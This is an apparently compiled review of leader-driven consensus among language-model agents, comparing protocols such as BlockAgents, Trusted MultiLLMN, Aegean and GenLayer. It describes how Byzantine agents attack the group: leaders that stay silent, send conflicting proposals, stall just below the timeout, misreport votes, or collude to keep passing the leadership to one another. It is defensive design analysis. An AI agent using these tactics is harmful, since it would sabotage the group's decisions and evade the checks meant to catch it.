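# Leader-driven consensus among language-model agents and attacks on the leader

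## Leaders, votes and faulty agents: the background

In leader-driven consensus, a group of language-model agents settles on one answer. An agent here is a program that calls a language model to produce answers, messages or votes. One agent, the leader, proposes an answer. The other agents, the followers, vote on it, and if enough of them approve, the group adopts it. If too few approve, or if the leader sends nothing, another agent takes over as leader. The procedure comes from distributed computing, where engineers have used it since the late 1980s to keep several copies of one service consistent.

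People put several agents on one question because a single agent is unreliable. A language model sometimes invents facts or drifts away from the question, and a service that depends on one agent stops when that agent stops. Jo and Park (2025) give both reasons in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. They also consider open networks that pool computing power and keep their records on a public blockchain, where the agents belong to strangers. An agent's owner there may want the group to fail or to return an advertisement instead of an answer.

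When several agents each produce an answer, the group has to pick one. If seven agents work without a leader and each sends its answer to all the others, they send 42 messages, and every agent must read six texts and compare them with its own. With a leader, one agent sends a text to the other six, and each replies yes or no. The reduction in reading matters more than the reduction in messages, because reading and judging a text requires a call to a model.

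### One faulty agent among four

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, must decide whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe. D is faulty. A proposal needs three of the four votes to pass, and this minimum is called the quorum.

D has a crash fault if it works correctly until some moment and then sends nothing more. D has a Byzantine fault if it may do anything, such as tell A one thing and B another, vote for a plainly false answer, fall silent at the worst moment, or collude with other faulty agents.

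If A leads and proposes "covered", the proposal gets three votes, from A, B and C, and D cannot change the outcome. If D leads and sends nothing, the followers cannot tell whether it is dead or slow, so they use a timeout, a fixed waiting time after which they turn to the next leader. D might instead send "covered" to A and "not covered" to B and C. Then "covered" has two votes, from A and D, while "not covered" has three, from B, C and D. A has no decision yet, but no two honest agents have accepted different answers.

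Safety means that honest agents never accept conflicting decisions, and liveness means that the group eventually reaches a decision. D threatened liveness by staying silent and safety by sending its double message. The quorum of three preserved safety. With a quorum of two, D could have gotten both answers accepted.

### Why three agents are too few

The word "Byzantine" comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The three researchers had introduced the problem in earlier work, and Lamport later wrote that they wrote the 1982 paper mainly to give it the new name.

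Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor and messages carry no signatures. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

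Adding a fourth general solves this problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority of the three reports he then has. If the commander is loyal, at most one of those reports is false, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same result. The exchange takes nine messages for one general's order. It would take 36 if all four generals had to share their opinions, which again shows that a group needs fewer messages when only one member proposes.

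In general, with *n* agents of which *f* are Byzantine, the group needs

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A shorter argument gives the same number for a voting protocol. Castro and Liskov (2002) make it for replicated computer services in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*. The *f* Byzantine agents may never answer, so the group must be able to decide on *n* − *f* votes. Any two sets of *n* − *f* agents have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. The agents that failed to answer may have been honest but slow, so up to *f* of the common members may be Byzantine. That leaves at least *n* − 3*f* honest agents in both sets. The group needs at least one, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

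With exactly 3*f* + 1 agents, a quorum is 2*f* + 1 agents. Any two quorums share at least *f* + 1 agents, at most *f* of whom are Byzantine, so they share at least one honest agent. An honest agent does not vote for two conflicting proposals in the same attempt, so two such proposals cannot both reach a quorum. For example, with four agents, quorums have three members and any two share at least two, while with seven agents, quorums have five members and any two share at least three.

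A system with more than 3*f* + 1 agents needs a quorum larger than 2*f* + 1. Two quorums of size *q* overlap in at least 2*q* − *n* agents, and this overlap must exceed *f*, so *q* must be larger than (*n* + *f*)/2. With ten agents and *f* = 2, a quorum needs seven votes. A quorum of 2*f* + 1, or five, would be too small because two groups of five can have no agents in common.

### What the bound assumes about delay

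The number of agents a group needs also depends on what its designer can assume about message delays. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer worked out the smallest possible group for each combination of fault and delay in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). In their middle case, partial synchrony, either a maximum delay exists but nobody knows it, or the maximum is known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards.

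| Kind of fault | Maximum delay known and always kept | Partial synchrony | No maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number of faults tolerable | 2*f* + 1 | impossible, even for one fault |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any number of faults tolerable | 3*f* + 1 | impossible, even for one fault |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | impossible, even for one fault |

Signatures help only when the maximum message delay is known. In that case, two contradictory orders signed by the commander expose him. Under partial synchrony, a missing message may just be late, so the requirement returns to 3*f* + 1. Designs that claim to tolerate nearly half their agents being faulty usually assume known delays. Jo and Park, for instance, assume a maximum delay fixed in advance and so require only an honest majority.

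Partial synchrony is the more realistic assumption for agents on an open network. Under it, the leader-based protocol that Castro and Liskov (1999) presented in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* guarantees safety however late messages arrive, but guarantees liveness only if delays do not grow without limit. An attacker who floods the network can therefore delay a decision for as long as the flood lasts, but cannot make honest members accept two different decisions.

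### When the voters are language models

The classical results concern machines that compute the same thing. Castro and Liskov require every replica to be deterministic, so that the same operations in the same order give the same results. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting requires identical output from all processors that work properly. Language-model agents fail to meet this requirement on almost every question that needs more than a one-word answer.

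Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, measured how far apart honest agents' answers are. They turned each answer into a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measured its angle from the centre of the group. One honest answer in ten lay 0.992 radians or more from the centre, while their filter for suspicious answers cut off at 0.65. Attacks that kept the right verdict but corrupted the reasoning sat at typical distances of 0.58 to 0.85, well inside the honest spread. A stricter output format shrank that spread about twentyfold, which is a good reason to have agents vote on a short structured answer rather than free prose.

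Followers therefore cannot check a leader's proposal by comparing it with their own, character by character. They have to judge whether it is good enough, and their judgments vary. In one example from Jo and Park, eight honest evaluator agents scored ten answers to an exam question. One correct answer got 100 points from one evaluator and 19 from another. Its combined score was 55.6, while a wrong answer scored 83.0.

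Papers disagree on whether an honest agent that is simply wrong should count towards *f*. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as crash faults and so needs only 2*f* + 1 agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that follows the protocol but gives bad answers as Byzantine, on the grounds that the other agents cannot tell its mistakes from sabotage. Its main test had seven agents, two weak and one hostile, and set the fault limit at three, one more than a leader-driven vote among seven could tolerate.

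For safety, an agent that errs but sends the same vote to everybody may be left out of the count of faulty agents, because it cannot help two conflicting proposals both reach a quorum. For liveness, it should be counted. If D is silent and C, in good faith, rejects a sound proposal from A, only two votes remain and the attempt fails. Treating such errors as crash faults seems too lenient when wrong agents vote, because a crashed agent never supports a false answer. The smaller number works where a trusted program counts all the votes, at most *f* agents err, and the rest give matching answers.

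Castro and Liskov warn that replication brings little benefit when the replicas tend to fail together. Four agents that call the same model share its blind spots, so a question that misleads one may well mislead all four, whatever value of *f* the designer chose.

A protocol can therefore satisfy every guarantee about agreement and still deliver a false answer, if enough honest agents believe it. Lamport and colleagues already wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they declined to define "bad plan" and relied on a robust vote instead.

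A consensus protocol can even deliver an answer that most honest agents reject. Xu and colleagues found such a case in their own protocol, in which agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Five honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". Two Byzantine agents also voted "support", tying the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule favoured "support". Five votes met the quorum, so the group issued a fully certified decision for the honest minority's view, even though every theorem about the protocol still held. A four-line code change fixed the problem by requiring a verdict to lead by at least one vote.

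Time is the other large difference. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one, because the work at each step was small. A call to a language model takes seconds or minutes. In Jo and Park's prototype, the agreement phase alone took about 221 seconds. The protocol that Lee and colleagues propose needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds of discussion, or 49 calls for seven agents and three rounds. These delays also make the timeout hard to set. If the followers wait 60 seconds and an honest leader's model needs 90, they will replace that leader, and the next one may time out too.

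Language-model agents can also fail to agree when none of them is Byzantine. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number in which no agent had a stake. This part of the study had no leader and no Byzantine agents. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and most of the others did not finish. The larger of the two models reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention possible Byzantine agents, and in 59.1% when they did. Both models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Still, they are a reason to have ordinary program code count votes and replace leaders, and to ask the model only for answers and judgements.

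### An attacker who controls successive leaders

In July 2025, Jo and Park brought these strands together in a criticism of existing leader-driven systems, in which agents vote on one leader's proposal at a time. If that leader is malicious, the attempt fails and the group starts again under another leader. An attacker who controls or can disable each leader in turn can therefore keep forcing restarts without needing enough votes to pass a false answer. This is an attack on liveness, and safety can stay intact.

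A failed attempt wastes more time and computation than in a conventional system. When a leader is silent, the followers must wait for a timeout, which has to be long because models are slow. When a leader sends a plausible but unacceptable answer, the followers also use model calls to judge it. In a group of seven agents, six followers each make at least one call before rejecting the answer. An honest leader with a poor answer can waste an attempt in the same way, so both the attacker's agents and the group's own mistakes add to the delay.

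Jo and Park also complain that a quorum may accept a weak proposal from the leader even when another agent has a better answer.

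## Tracing a decision through the leader

The damage a bad leader can do depends on who becomes leader, what the leader sends, what the followers compute, how many votes a proposal needs, and what happens when it gets too few. Short descriptions of a protocol often leave out these details, which differ widely among three research designs (BlockAgents, Trusted MultiLLMN and Aegean) and GenLayer, a blockchain whose members use language models to judge transactions.

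### A race to lead

Chen and colleagues presented BlockAgents in 2024 at the ACM Turing Award Celebration Conference in China. The steps below come from Jo and Park's summary of the protocol, not from the original specification. Jo and Park wrote their summary a year later, while arguing for a rival design.

In BlockAgents, worker agents write answers and evaluator agents judge them. Each evaluator tries to assemble a block (a batch of records for a blockchain) that contains its assessments and the corresponding rewards. The first evaluator to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the block over several rounds, and it joins the chain if a majority of them votes for it. If no majority forms within a preset number of rounds, the group starts again under a new leader.

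The leader thus proposes a verdict on other agents' answers, not an answer of its own. Suppose A, B, C and D are evaluators for the burst-pipe question, and the faulty D is the first to send a block, which gives full marks to a plainly false answer. A, B and C object, but the debate continues until it reaches its limit. If the limit is five rounds and each evaluator makes one model call per round, the three honest evaluators make 15 calls before D's turn as leader ends. A single vote would have taken three. However, debate may save an honest leader's block that needs explaining, so lowering the limit loses some good proposals along with the bad ones.

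The race may favour dishonest evaluators, because an honest one has to read every answer before it can complete its block, while a dishonest one can make up its assessments and finish first. A check on the block's validity might catch made-up assessments, but Jo and Park do not specify what the check covers or whether an evaluator whose block has just failed may compete again. If the check is weak and failed leaders may compete again, a few fast, dishonest evaluators could lead most of the time.

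A simple majority is also a small quorum for a group with Byzantine members. With seven evaluators, two of them Byzantine, a majority is four, but the overlap rule for quorums requires five. Two groups of four may share only one member, and that member may be a Byzantine evaluator that voted for two conflicting blocks. A protocol that relies on a majority therefore needs another way to expose double votes, such as a vote record that every member can read.

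Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, quote results in which BlockAgents kept the effect of poisoning attacks on accuracy below 3% and the success rate of backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger, below 5%. Both figures concern wrong answers, so they don't measure how long a run of bad leaders could delay a decision.

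### The agent that receives the question leads

In Luo and colleagues' own system, Trusted MultiLLMN, a user sends a question to any agent in the network, and that agent starts as the leader without a race or an election. An attacker who runs a popular agent will therefore lead often.

A clustering step groups the agents by how much the others trust them and how quickly their messages arrive, and picks one core agent for each cluster. Only the core agents vote, and the rest receive the result. In Luo and colleagues' main simulations, five of the ten models voted.

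An attempt has two phases, prepare and commit, and each phase ends with a count of votes. In outline it runs as follows:

1. The leader writes an answer, encrypts it together with the question, and sends both to the followers.
2. Each follower decrypts the message and checks that it is authentic. It then writes its own answer to the question and compares the two. It votes 0 if it judges its own answer better and 1 otherwise, and returns the vote along with its own answer.
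3. The leader adds its own voting weight to the weights of the followers that voted 1. If the sum exceeds two thirds of the total, it combines the votes into a threshold signature, a single signature that a group can produce only if enough of its members take part. This completes the prepare phase.
4. In the commit phase, the leader sends this signature to the followers as proof of the vote. They check it, delete the leader's previous proof and send back a confirmation.
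5. If the confirmations also carry more than two thirds of the weight, the leader stores the answer in a block with a timestamp and a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. The user receives the answer.

The leader sets each agent's weight from its earlier conduct and the quality of its answers, and the weights add up to one. Suppose A has a weight of 0.30, B 0.30, C 0.25 and D 0.15. If A leads and both B and C approve, A's answer has a combined weight of 0.85 behind it, and D cannot stop it. If C prefers its own answer and D sends nothing, A and B have only 0.60 between them, and the attempt fails even though nobody has found an error in A's answer.

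If a message fails a follower's authenticity check, the follower discards it and sends no vote. The leader cannot tell this apart from a dead follower or a lost reply. A designer who wants to find out later why an attempt failed should have followers return a signed rejection with a reason.

The followers begin writing their answers only after the leader's has arrived, so if each answer takes 30 seconds, a minute passes before anyone can vote. In Luo and colleagues' overview of the system, all the agents write and circulate their answers before the consensus phase begins, which would cut the wait to 30 seconds, but their algorithms follow the slower order.

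All messages pass through the leader. With seven voting agents, the leader sends two messages to each of the six followers and receives two back from each, for a total of 24, and the number grows in proportion to the size of the group. In Castro and Liskov's protocol the replicas also exchange messages with each other, so the number grows with the square of the group's size. Routing everything through the leader takes fewer messages, but followers receive only the information the leader sends them. The leader counts the votes, and if it goes silent after step 2, followers cannot find out whether the answer passed. Neither algorithm gives followers a timeout after which they may act on their own.

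Trusted MultiLLMN also doesn't guarantee that the group will approve consistent answers under different leaders. Each agent keeps a separate chain for the questions on which it led, and the others store copies. Luo and colleagues prove that conflicting blocks cannot both pass, but only for blocks from the same leader. If one user asks A about the burst pipe and another asks B, the group may approve "covered" on A's chain and "not covered" on B's, because a follower votes 1 for any answer it thinks is no worse than its own. This may do little harm for general advice, but a group that has to act on one shared decision needs a further rule about whose chain counts.

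### When the failed leader picks its successor

Both algorithms end a failed attempt with the words "Consensus termination". The next step appears only in a flow chart in Luo, Sun and colleagues' May 2025 preprint. If the prepare vote fails, the leader selects another agent to replace it, and the process starts again. If the commit vote fails, the chart indicates malicious behaviour by the leader, and the network advises the user to try another model.

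One argument for letting a failed leader choose its successor is that, by the end of the prepare phase, it has received every follower's answer and vote. An honest leader that loses the vote is therefore better placed than any other agent to identify the best alternative answer. If it hands over to the agent that wrote that answer, the next attempt will probably succeed.

If the leader is dishonest, the same rule lets an attacker keep the leadership. Suppose two of seven agents, D and E, are Byzantine and work together. D receives a question, proposes nonsense, loses the vote and names E as the next leader. E then does the same and names D. Nothing in the flow chart stops them from repeating this forever, so two Byzantine agents are enough to block a question permanently. If the leadership instead passed through all seven agents in a fixed order, the number of Byzantine agents would limit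 the delay, because D and E could spoil at most two attempts in a row before an honest agent had its turn.

A crashed leader cannot name a replacement, and the followers have no procedure for choosing one. The user will presumably give up and ask another agent, but then the timeout is however long the user is willing to wait.

Jo and Park describe Trusted MultiLLMN more simply, as a protocol in which each attempt has a different leader. Their version is easier to analyse, and it is safer than the one in the flow chart because the failed leader has no influence over the choice of the next one. A delay calculated for rotation will therefore be too short for a system built from the preprint.

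The journal version, published online in October 2025 as part of the 2026 volume, no longer contains the flow chart. Luo and colleagues still mention "leader re-election" several times and list fewer re-elections as an advantage of the system, but they give no rule for carrying one out. They add a list of threats that includes collusion and agents that deliberately withhold votes to delay a decision. In their proof of liveness, the same leader proposes again after increasingly long waits, which helps when the network is slow but not when the leader deliberately fails.

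A new example in the journal version comes closer to rotation. A fleet of self-driving cars meets a pile-up, and the model in each car drafts instructions for the whole fleet. The other cars then vote on the drafts one at a time until a draft wins more than two thirds of the weighted vote. Failed leaders don't pick their successors in this example, but Luo and colleagues don't say who sets the order.

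They tested the idea on 20 written accident descriptions with four models. Volunteers gave the group's instructions an average of 92.25 points out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. The test included no hostile model, so it measured the quality of the answers but not how well the method replaces bad leaders. The method also suits this setting poorly, because the cars in the example have only milliseconds to decide and a model call takes far longer.

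The rule for a failed commit vote is also flawed, because an honest leader can be judged malicious. Suppose A is an honest leader and the weights are the same as before. A's answer passes the prepare vote, but the network then loses B's confirmation and D deliberately withholds its own. A and C together have a weight of only 0.55, so the commit vote fails and A counts as malicious under the flow chart. A safer rule would be to record only that the confirmations fell short, and to call the leader malicious only on evidence that others can check, such as two conflicting messages with the leader's signature.

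When a commit vote fails, the user can turn to any agent in the network, so a Byzantine leader cannot install its accomplice. In this respect, the group recovers more safely than it does after a failed prepare vote.

### An elected leader that inherits earlier work

The protocols described so far discard most of the work when a leader fails. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Aegean, a protocol that preserves this work in groups that refine their answers over several rounds.

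Aegean deals with a milder kind of fault. Ruan and colleagues assume only crash faults, which can come from a failed server, a broken network connection or a model that never finishes its reasoning. They make no claim about agents that lie or collude, so those attacks are no test of their design. In return, the group needs only a majority as its quorum and can lose just under half of its members. (The limit they print, (*N* − 1)/2 rounded up, is slightly too generous for even numbers. With four agents it would allow two to fail, and the two survivors are not a majority.)

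Aegean divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, so a term corresponds to an attempt. The operator may choose the first leader in advance. Later leaders win an election modelled on Raft, a widely used consensus protocol for machines that may crash but do not send false messages. An agent that has waited too long for progress moves to the next term number and asks all the others for their votes. An agent that receives a request with a higher number than its own adopts that number and votes for the sender. Each agent may vote only once per term, and a candidate becomes leader when it has a majority, including its own vote.

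An election can fail when the vote splits. Suppose A has crashed in a group of five, and B and C both stand in term 2. B gets its own vote and D's, while C gets its own and E's. Neither has the three votes it needs, so the agents time out again and hold another election in term 3. The failed election adds waiting time but no model calls, because agents can cast this kind of vote without a language model.

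The leader sends the task to all agents, and each writes a solution. Once a majority of the solutions has arrived, the leader sends the whole set to all agents. Each agent reads the set, reasons again and returns a refined solution. The leader collects a majority of these and sends them out as the next set, repeating the process until enough of the refined solutions match for the group to reach a decision. The leader's own solution is one among several, and the followers never vote yes or no on it.

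By default, Ruan and colleagues use three agents and require two of them to give the same answer in two consecutive rounds. In one of their examples, the agents have to continue a sequence of prime numbers. At first one agent gives the correct answer, 13, and the other two answer 17, so an immediate majority vote would have returned the wrong number. After the agents read one another's reasoning, the two that were wrong switch to 13.

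Their measurements support both conditions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three models reached about 98% accuracy when agreement had to last two rounds, and 85% when one round was enough. Requiring three or four rounds brought no further gain. With five models on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the first answer arrived in 17 seconds and was almost always wrong. Waiting for three matching answers took 1,346 seconds, and the agreed answer was right about 43% of the time. Waiting for five took 1,695 seconds and did not improve accuracy.

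Waiting for a majority instead of everyone also keeps a slow follower from holding up the group. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the fastest of three commercial models needed 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest needed 370.6. No one model was always the slowest, so the operator could not have prevented the delays by removing one model. A slow leader, however, still holds up every round until the others replace it.

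When a new leader takes office, it asks the other agents for the latest set of solutions they have stored. It waits for a majority to reply, picks the set with the highest term number, using the highest round number to break ties, and continues from there. Suppose A has sent out the third set, B and C have stored it and replied, and A has announced an answer and then crashed. D and E still have the second set. E wins the election and needs the stored sets of three of the four surviving agents, counting its own. Any three of them include B or C, so E will find the third set. The group loses the time spent on waiting and the election, and perhaps one unfinished round, but keeps the solutions it had already worked out.

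Because of this handover, the leader may announce a solution from one set only after a majority has sent back refinements of that set, even if the operator sets no other condition. By then a majority has also stored the set, so no crash can erase the basis of an announced answer.

Ruan and colleagues prove that later answers are never worse than earlier ones, but the proof assumes that an agent reading several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. They tested this assumption by letting the small model Llama 3.1-8B read the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and the reverse. On AIME, the small model's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%. The assumption would require at least 70%, the share DeepSeek-R1 solved on its own, so the small model must have rejected or misread a fair number of correct solutions. With such models, answers tend to improve from round to round,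 but nothing guarantees it.

Their proof that Aegean always finishes is similarly limited to the basic rule, under which a leader can announce an answer after two rounds. If the operator also requires matching answers over several rounds, healthy agents could keep changing their answers. Electing another leader would not help, because the leader is not at fault. Ruan and colleagues capped their experiments at five rounds, and anyone who sets a cap must also decide what the group returns when it reaches it.

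The experiments measure latency, accuracy and the amount of text the models generate, and none of them stops a leader partway through. The handover is sound in theory, but nobody has yet reported how long it takes with real models.

### Giving up after the last leader

GenLayer comes closest to a system in use. Encapsulate's *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet* describes the Bradbury network as a testnet, a network for trials. It therefore shows how engineers have specified leader rotation, but not how rotation has performed under attack with real money at stake.

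Programs on GenLayer can call a language model or read a web page. An insurance contract, for example, could read a policy and decide whether it covers a burst pipe. Agents called validators check such decisions. They deposit tokens, known as a stake, and can lose them for dishonest conduct.

According to GenLayer's *Transaction Processing*, the network randomly selects a leader and a set of voters for each transaction, and validators with a larger stake are more likely to be chosen. An older GenLayer page, *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism* (2024), describes a default of five validators, including the leader, which projects can change. The leader runs the program and proposes the result. The other validators run the program themselves and submit encrypted votes. The leader then discloses the data from its run along with the decryption keys, and the validators reveal their votes. Because the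 votes stay hidden until then, a validator cannot avoid running the program by copying the majority.

The programmer decides what counts as agreement. GenLayer offers an exact match, a comparison in which a language model applies written criteria, and custom code. For the burst pipe, an exact match works if the program returns only "covered" or "not covered", but a paragraph of reasons needs one of the other two methods.

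If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result, but it is not final because anyone can appeal for a limited time. A new, larger group of validators examines each appeal. Its decision can also be appealed, up to a last round whose decision binds everyone. Appeals give the group a second chance to correct a wrong decision, which the three research designs do not offer. They also lengthen the wait, since a cautious user will not act on a result until the time for appeals has run out.

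If no majority forms, the transaction goes back to the proposing stage. An earlier version of the documentation, GenLayer's *Transaction Execution*, states explicitly that the leader rotates at this point. According to the current page, GenLayer's *Transaction execution*, the transaction becomes "Undetermined" once all the leaders have had a turn without agreement. An appeal can then send it back to the queue. If nobody appeals in time, the undetermined outcome becomes final.

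GenLayer limits the number of attempts, so a user eventually learns that the group has failed to decide and can turn to a human or another service. This is more useful than endless restarts, but it does not stop an attacker who only wants to prevent a decision. If an insurer pays nothing on an undetermined claim, for example, it gains from every failed attempt. Whoever writes the contract should therefore decide in advance what happens when the group reaches no result, and choose an outcome that rewards nobody for causing the failure.

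GenLayer's diagram of the process shows what happens when a vote has no majority, but not what happens when the leader never proposes a result. It also has all validators commit their votes before the reveal begins, and shows no next step if one of them stays silent. A running network must have timeouts for these cases, and judging GenLayer's resistance to attack requires knowing how long they are and who loses stake when they expire.

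GenLayer also claims that random selection makes it impossible for attackers to predict or target the validators for a transaction. This is plausible before the draw. Once others can identify the leader, however, it still has to run a program that may include a slow model call, and an attacker may have enough time to flood its connection. Random selection also doesn't protect against validators that the attacker already owns. An attacker with a fifth of the total stake can expect to lead about one transaction in five.

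### The four protocols compared

The entries for BlockAgents follow Jo and Park's summary.

| | BlockAgents | Trusted MultiLLMN | Aegean (crash faults only) | GenLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The evaluator that first broadcasts a valid block | The agent that receives the user's question | A preset agent at first, then the winner of an election | A validator drawn at random, with chances weighted by stake |
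| What the leader sends | A block of assessments and rewards | Its own answer, then proof of the first vote | The task, then sets of the agents' solutions | The result of running the program |
| What the followers compute | A judgement of the block, over several rounds of debate | Their own answer and a comparison with the leader's | A solution, then refined solutions | Their own run of the program and a comparison with the leader's result |
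| Quorum | A majority of the other evaluators | More than two thirds of the voting weight, in two votes | A majority in each round; by default, two of three answers must also match for two rounds | A majority of the validators drawn |
| What happens on failure | A new leader takes over after a preset number of rounds | Prepare vote: the failed leader picks its successor (preprint only; the journal version gives no rule). Commit vote: the user tries another model | After a timeout, the agents elect a new leader, which continues from the latest stored solutions | The leader rotates; after the last leader, the transaction becomes "Undetermined" |

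## Recognising a leader that is under attack

Followers see only which messages arrive and when, and from this they must judge whether their leader is malicious, broken, overloaded or bad at answering the question. A leader can spoil an attempt at consensus in five ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

| What the leader does | What followers observe | Do signatures expose it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
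| Sends nothing | The timeout expires | No | Liveness |
| Answers just before the timeout | A valid proposal that arrives late | No | Decisions still come, but far too slowly |
| Sends different proposals to different followers | One ordinary proposal each | Yes, once followers compare what they received | Liveness; safety too if the quorum is too small |
| Proposes something sure to fail | An authentic proposal that they reject | No, they prove who sent it but not why | Liveness; answer quality if some followers are lenient |
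| Misreports the votes | A result without the votes behind it | Invented approvals: yes. Hidden approvals: only if followers compare votes | Invented approvals: safety and answer quality. Hidden approvals: liveness |

If the faulty D leads the group of four and sends one answer to A and another to B and C, nobody notices until they compare answers. *Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2011) describes a replication protocol in which every server forwards a proposal to the others when it first receives it. Two proposals with the same number and the leader's signature but different contents prove misconduct, and any server can check this proof.

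The proof requires digital signatures. Many fast protocols instead use message authentication codes, which are check values that two parties compute with a shared secret key. With these codes, B can verify that a message came from D but cannot prove it to C. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) showed that such codes can cause a group to replace an honest leader. They had a faulty client send requests whose codes were valid only for the leader. The followers in Castro and Liskov's protocol could not verify the requests the leader passed on, so they replaced one leader after another, and throughput fell to zero.

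If an honest leader's message gets lost and the leader calls its language model again to replace it, the second proposal will probably be worded differently. The mismatch can then make the leader look compromised. Leaders should therefore store the first text and resend only that.

*T-RBFT* (2026) describes a consensus design for blockchains with a known membership. To stop the leader from inventing approvals, the design requires it to collect signed replies from more than three quarters of the group and give the client the combined signature. The leader could still discard real approvals and announce that the vote had failed. Followers can detect this only if they also send their votes to one another or to a separate program that counts them.

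Signatures help less when the leader condenses written reports into one text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, note that a fluent answer with good citations does not show whether the senior agent weighed its subagents' reports or merely combined them. They tested which it had done by changing the reports and observing how the answer changed. Instructions that spelled out the senior agent's duties reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

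A proposal that is sure to fail may be obvious nonsense or a plausible answer with a flaw. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, makes a similar distinction and states that contradictory or nonsensical output is easier to detect than persuasive misbehaviour.

Followers can exclude an agent that signs conflicting proposals or invents approvals, because they can prove this to others. Silence, slowness and rejected proposals are only grounds for suspicion. Suspicion is enough to justify replacing the leader temporarily, since an honest agent loses little by giving up one turn.

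### The slow leader

In 2005 the US defence research agency DARPA arranged a mock attack on Steward, a replication system that Amir and colleagues had built. Steward met its safety and liveness requirements in every test, but one attack slowed it to 20% of its potential speed. After studying the attack, Steward's designers found that they could slow the system to about 1% of that speed. They call this a performance failure, in which the leader works as slowly as it can while behaving correctly enough to avoid suspicion.

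In Castro and Liskov's protocol, each follower keeps a queue of requests it has passed on to the leader, but times only the first. When that request goes through, the timer restarts for the next one. This makes the protocol vulnerable to a slow leader, which can keep its position by handling one request per follower in each timeout period, however long the queues grow. With seven servers, that is about seven requests per timeout.

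The measurements fit this estimate. On an emulated network spanning the United States, the protocol handled almost 850 updates a second when nothing was faulty. Under a slow leader, it handled fewer than 30 updates a second with a timeout of 300 milliseconds, and only two with the default timeout of five seconds.

Clement and colleagues had the leader delay its proposals by fixed amounts. They compared Castro and Liskov's protocol with Zyzzyva, a later protocol built for speed, and with their own design, Aardvark. The figures are in requests per second.

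| Delay added by the leader | Castro and Liskov | Zyzzyva | Aardvark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61,710 | 65,999 | 38,667 |
| 1 millisecond | 5,041 | 27,776 | 38,542 |
| 10 milliseconds | 4,853 | 5,029 | 37,340 |
| 100 milliseconds | 1,097 | crashed | 37,903 |

A one-millisecond delay by the leader reduced the throughput of Castro and Liskov's protocol by 92%, but was too short to trigger the leader's replacement.

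A leader can also delay requests from just one client. In the same protocol, a targeted client got 1.25 requests through per second while the others averaged 1,446 each. A monitor that measures only total throughput could easily miss this. In a group of agents, a leader might answer most questions promptly but stall every claim from one policyholder.

Stricter timers do not solve the problem. If followers timed every request separately, a busy but honest leader would miss some deadlines and be replaced, since followers do not know how fast an honest leader could work. Castro and Liskov's protocol also doubles the timeout each time the leader is replaced and has no way to reduce it. After a period of network trouble, the timeout can therefore remain long enough for a later slow leader to keep its position.

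Aardvark requires a new leader to send a proposal at least every 40 milliseconds. After five seconds, the leader must also reach 90% of the best throughput seen under recent leaders, and this requirement then rises step by step until the leader fails to meet it. Clement and colleagues estimate that a malicious leader must deliver about 95% of an honest leader's throughput to remain leader for as long as possible.

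Prime moves most of the leader's work to the other servers, which distribute the requests and report which ones they hold. The leader only sends regular summaries of a fixed maximum size, so its workload stays the same however busy the system is. The other servers measure the message delays among themselves, work out how quickly an honest leader could respond, and replace a leader that takes longer. Under attack, Prime still handled about 400 updates a second.

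Amir and colleagues object that Aardvark protects average throughput, but a bad leader may still delay a single request for a long time. For a group of agents that decides one question at a time, the delay of each request matters most, so Prime is the better model.

A leader can stall for longer without being detected when the agents are language models, because models vary widely in speed. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, the slowest commercial model took over sixty times as long as the fastest. A timeout long enough for the slowest model would let a fast leader stall for nearly as long. A designer could follow Prime by having all agents write their answers in advance, so that the leader only has to forward them. Followers could then hold the leader to the speed of the network, which varies far less than the speed of a model.

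### Malicious, compromised or cut off

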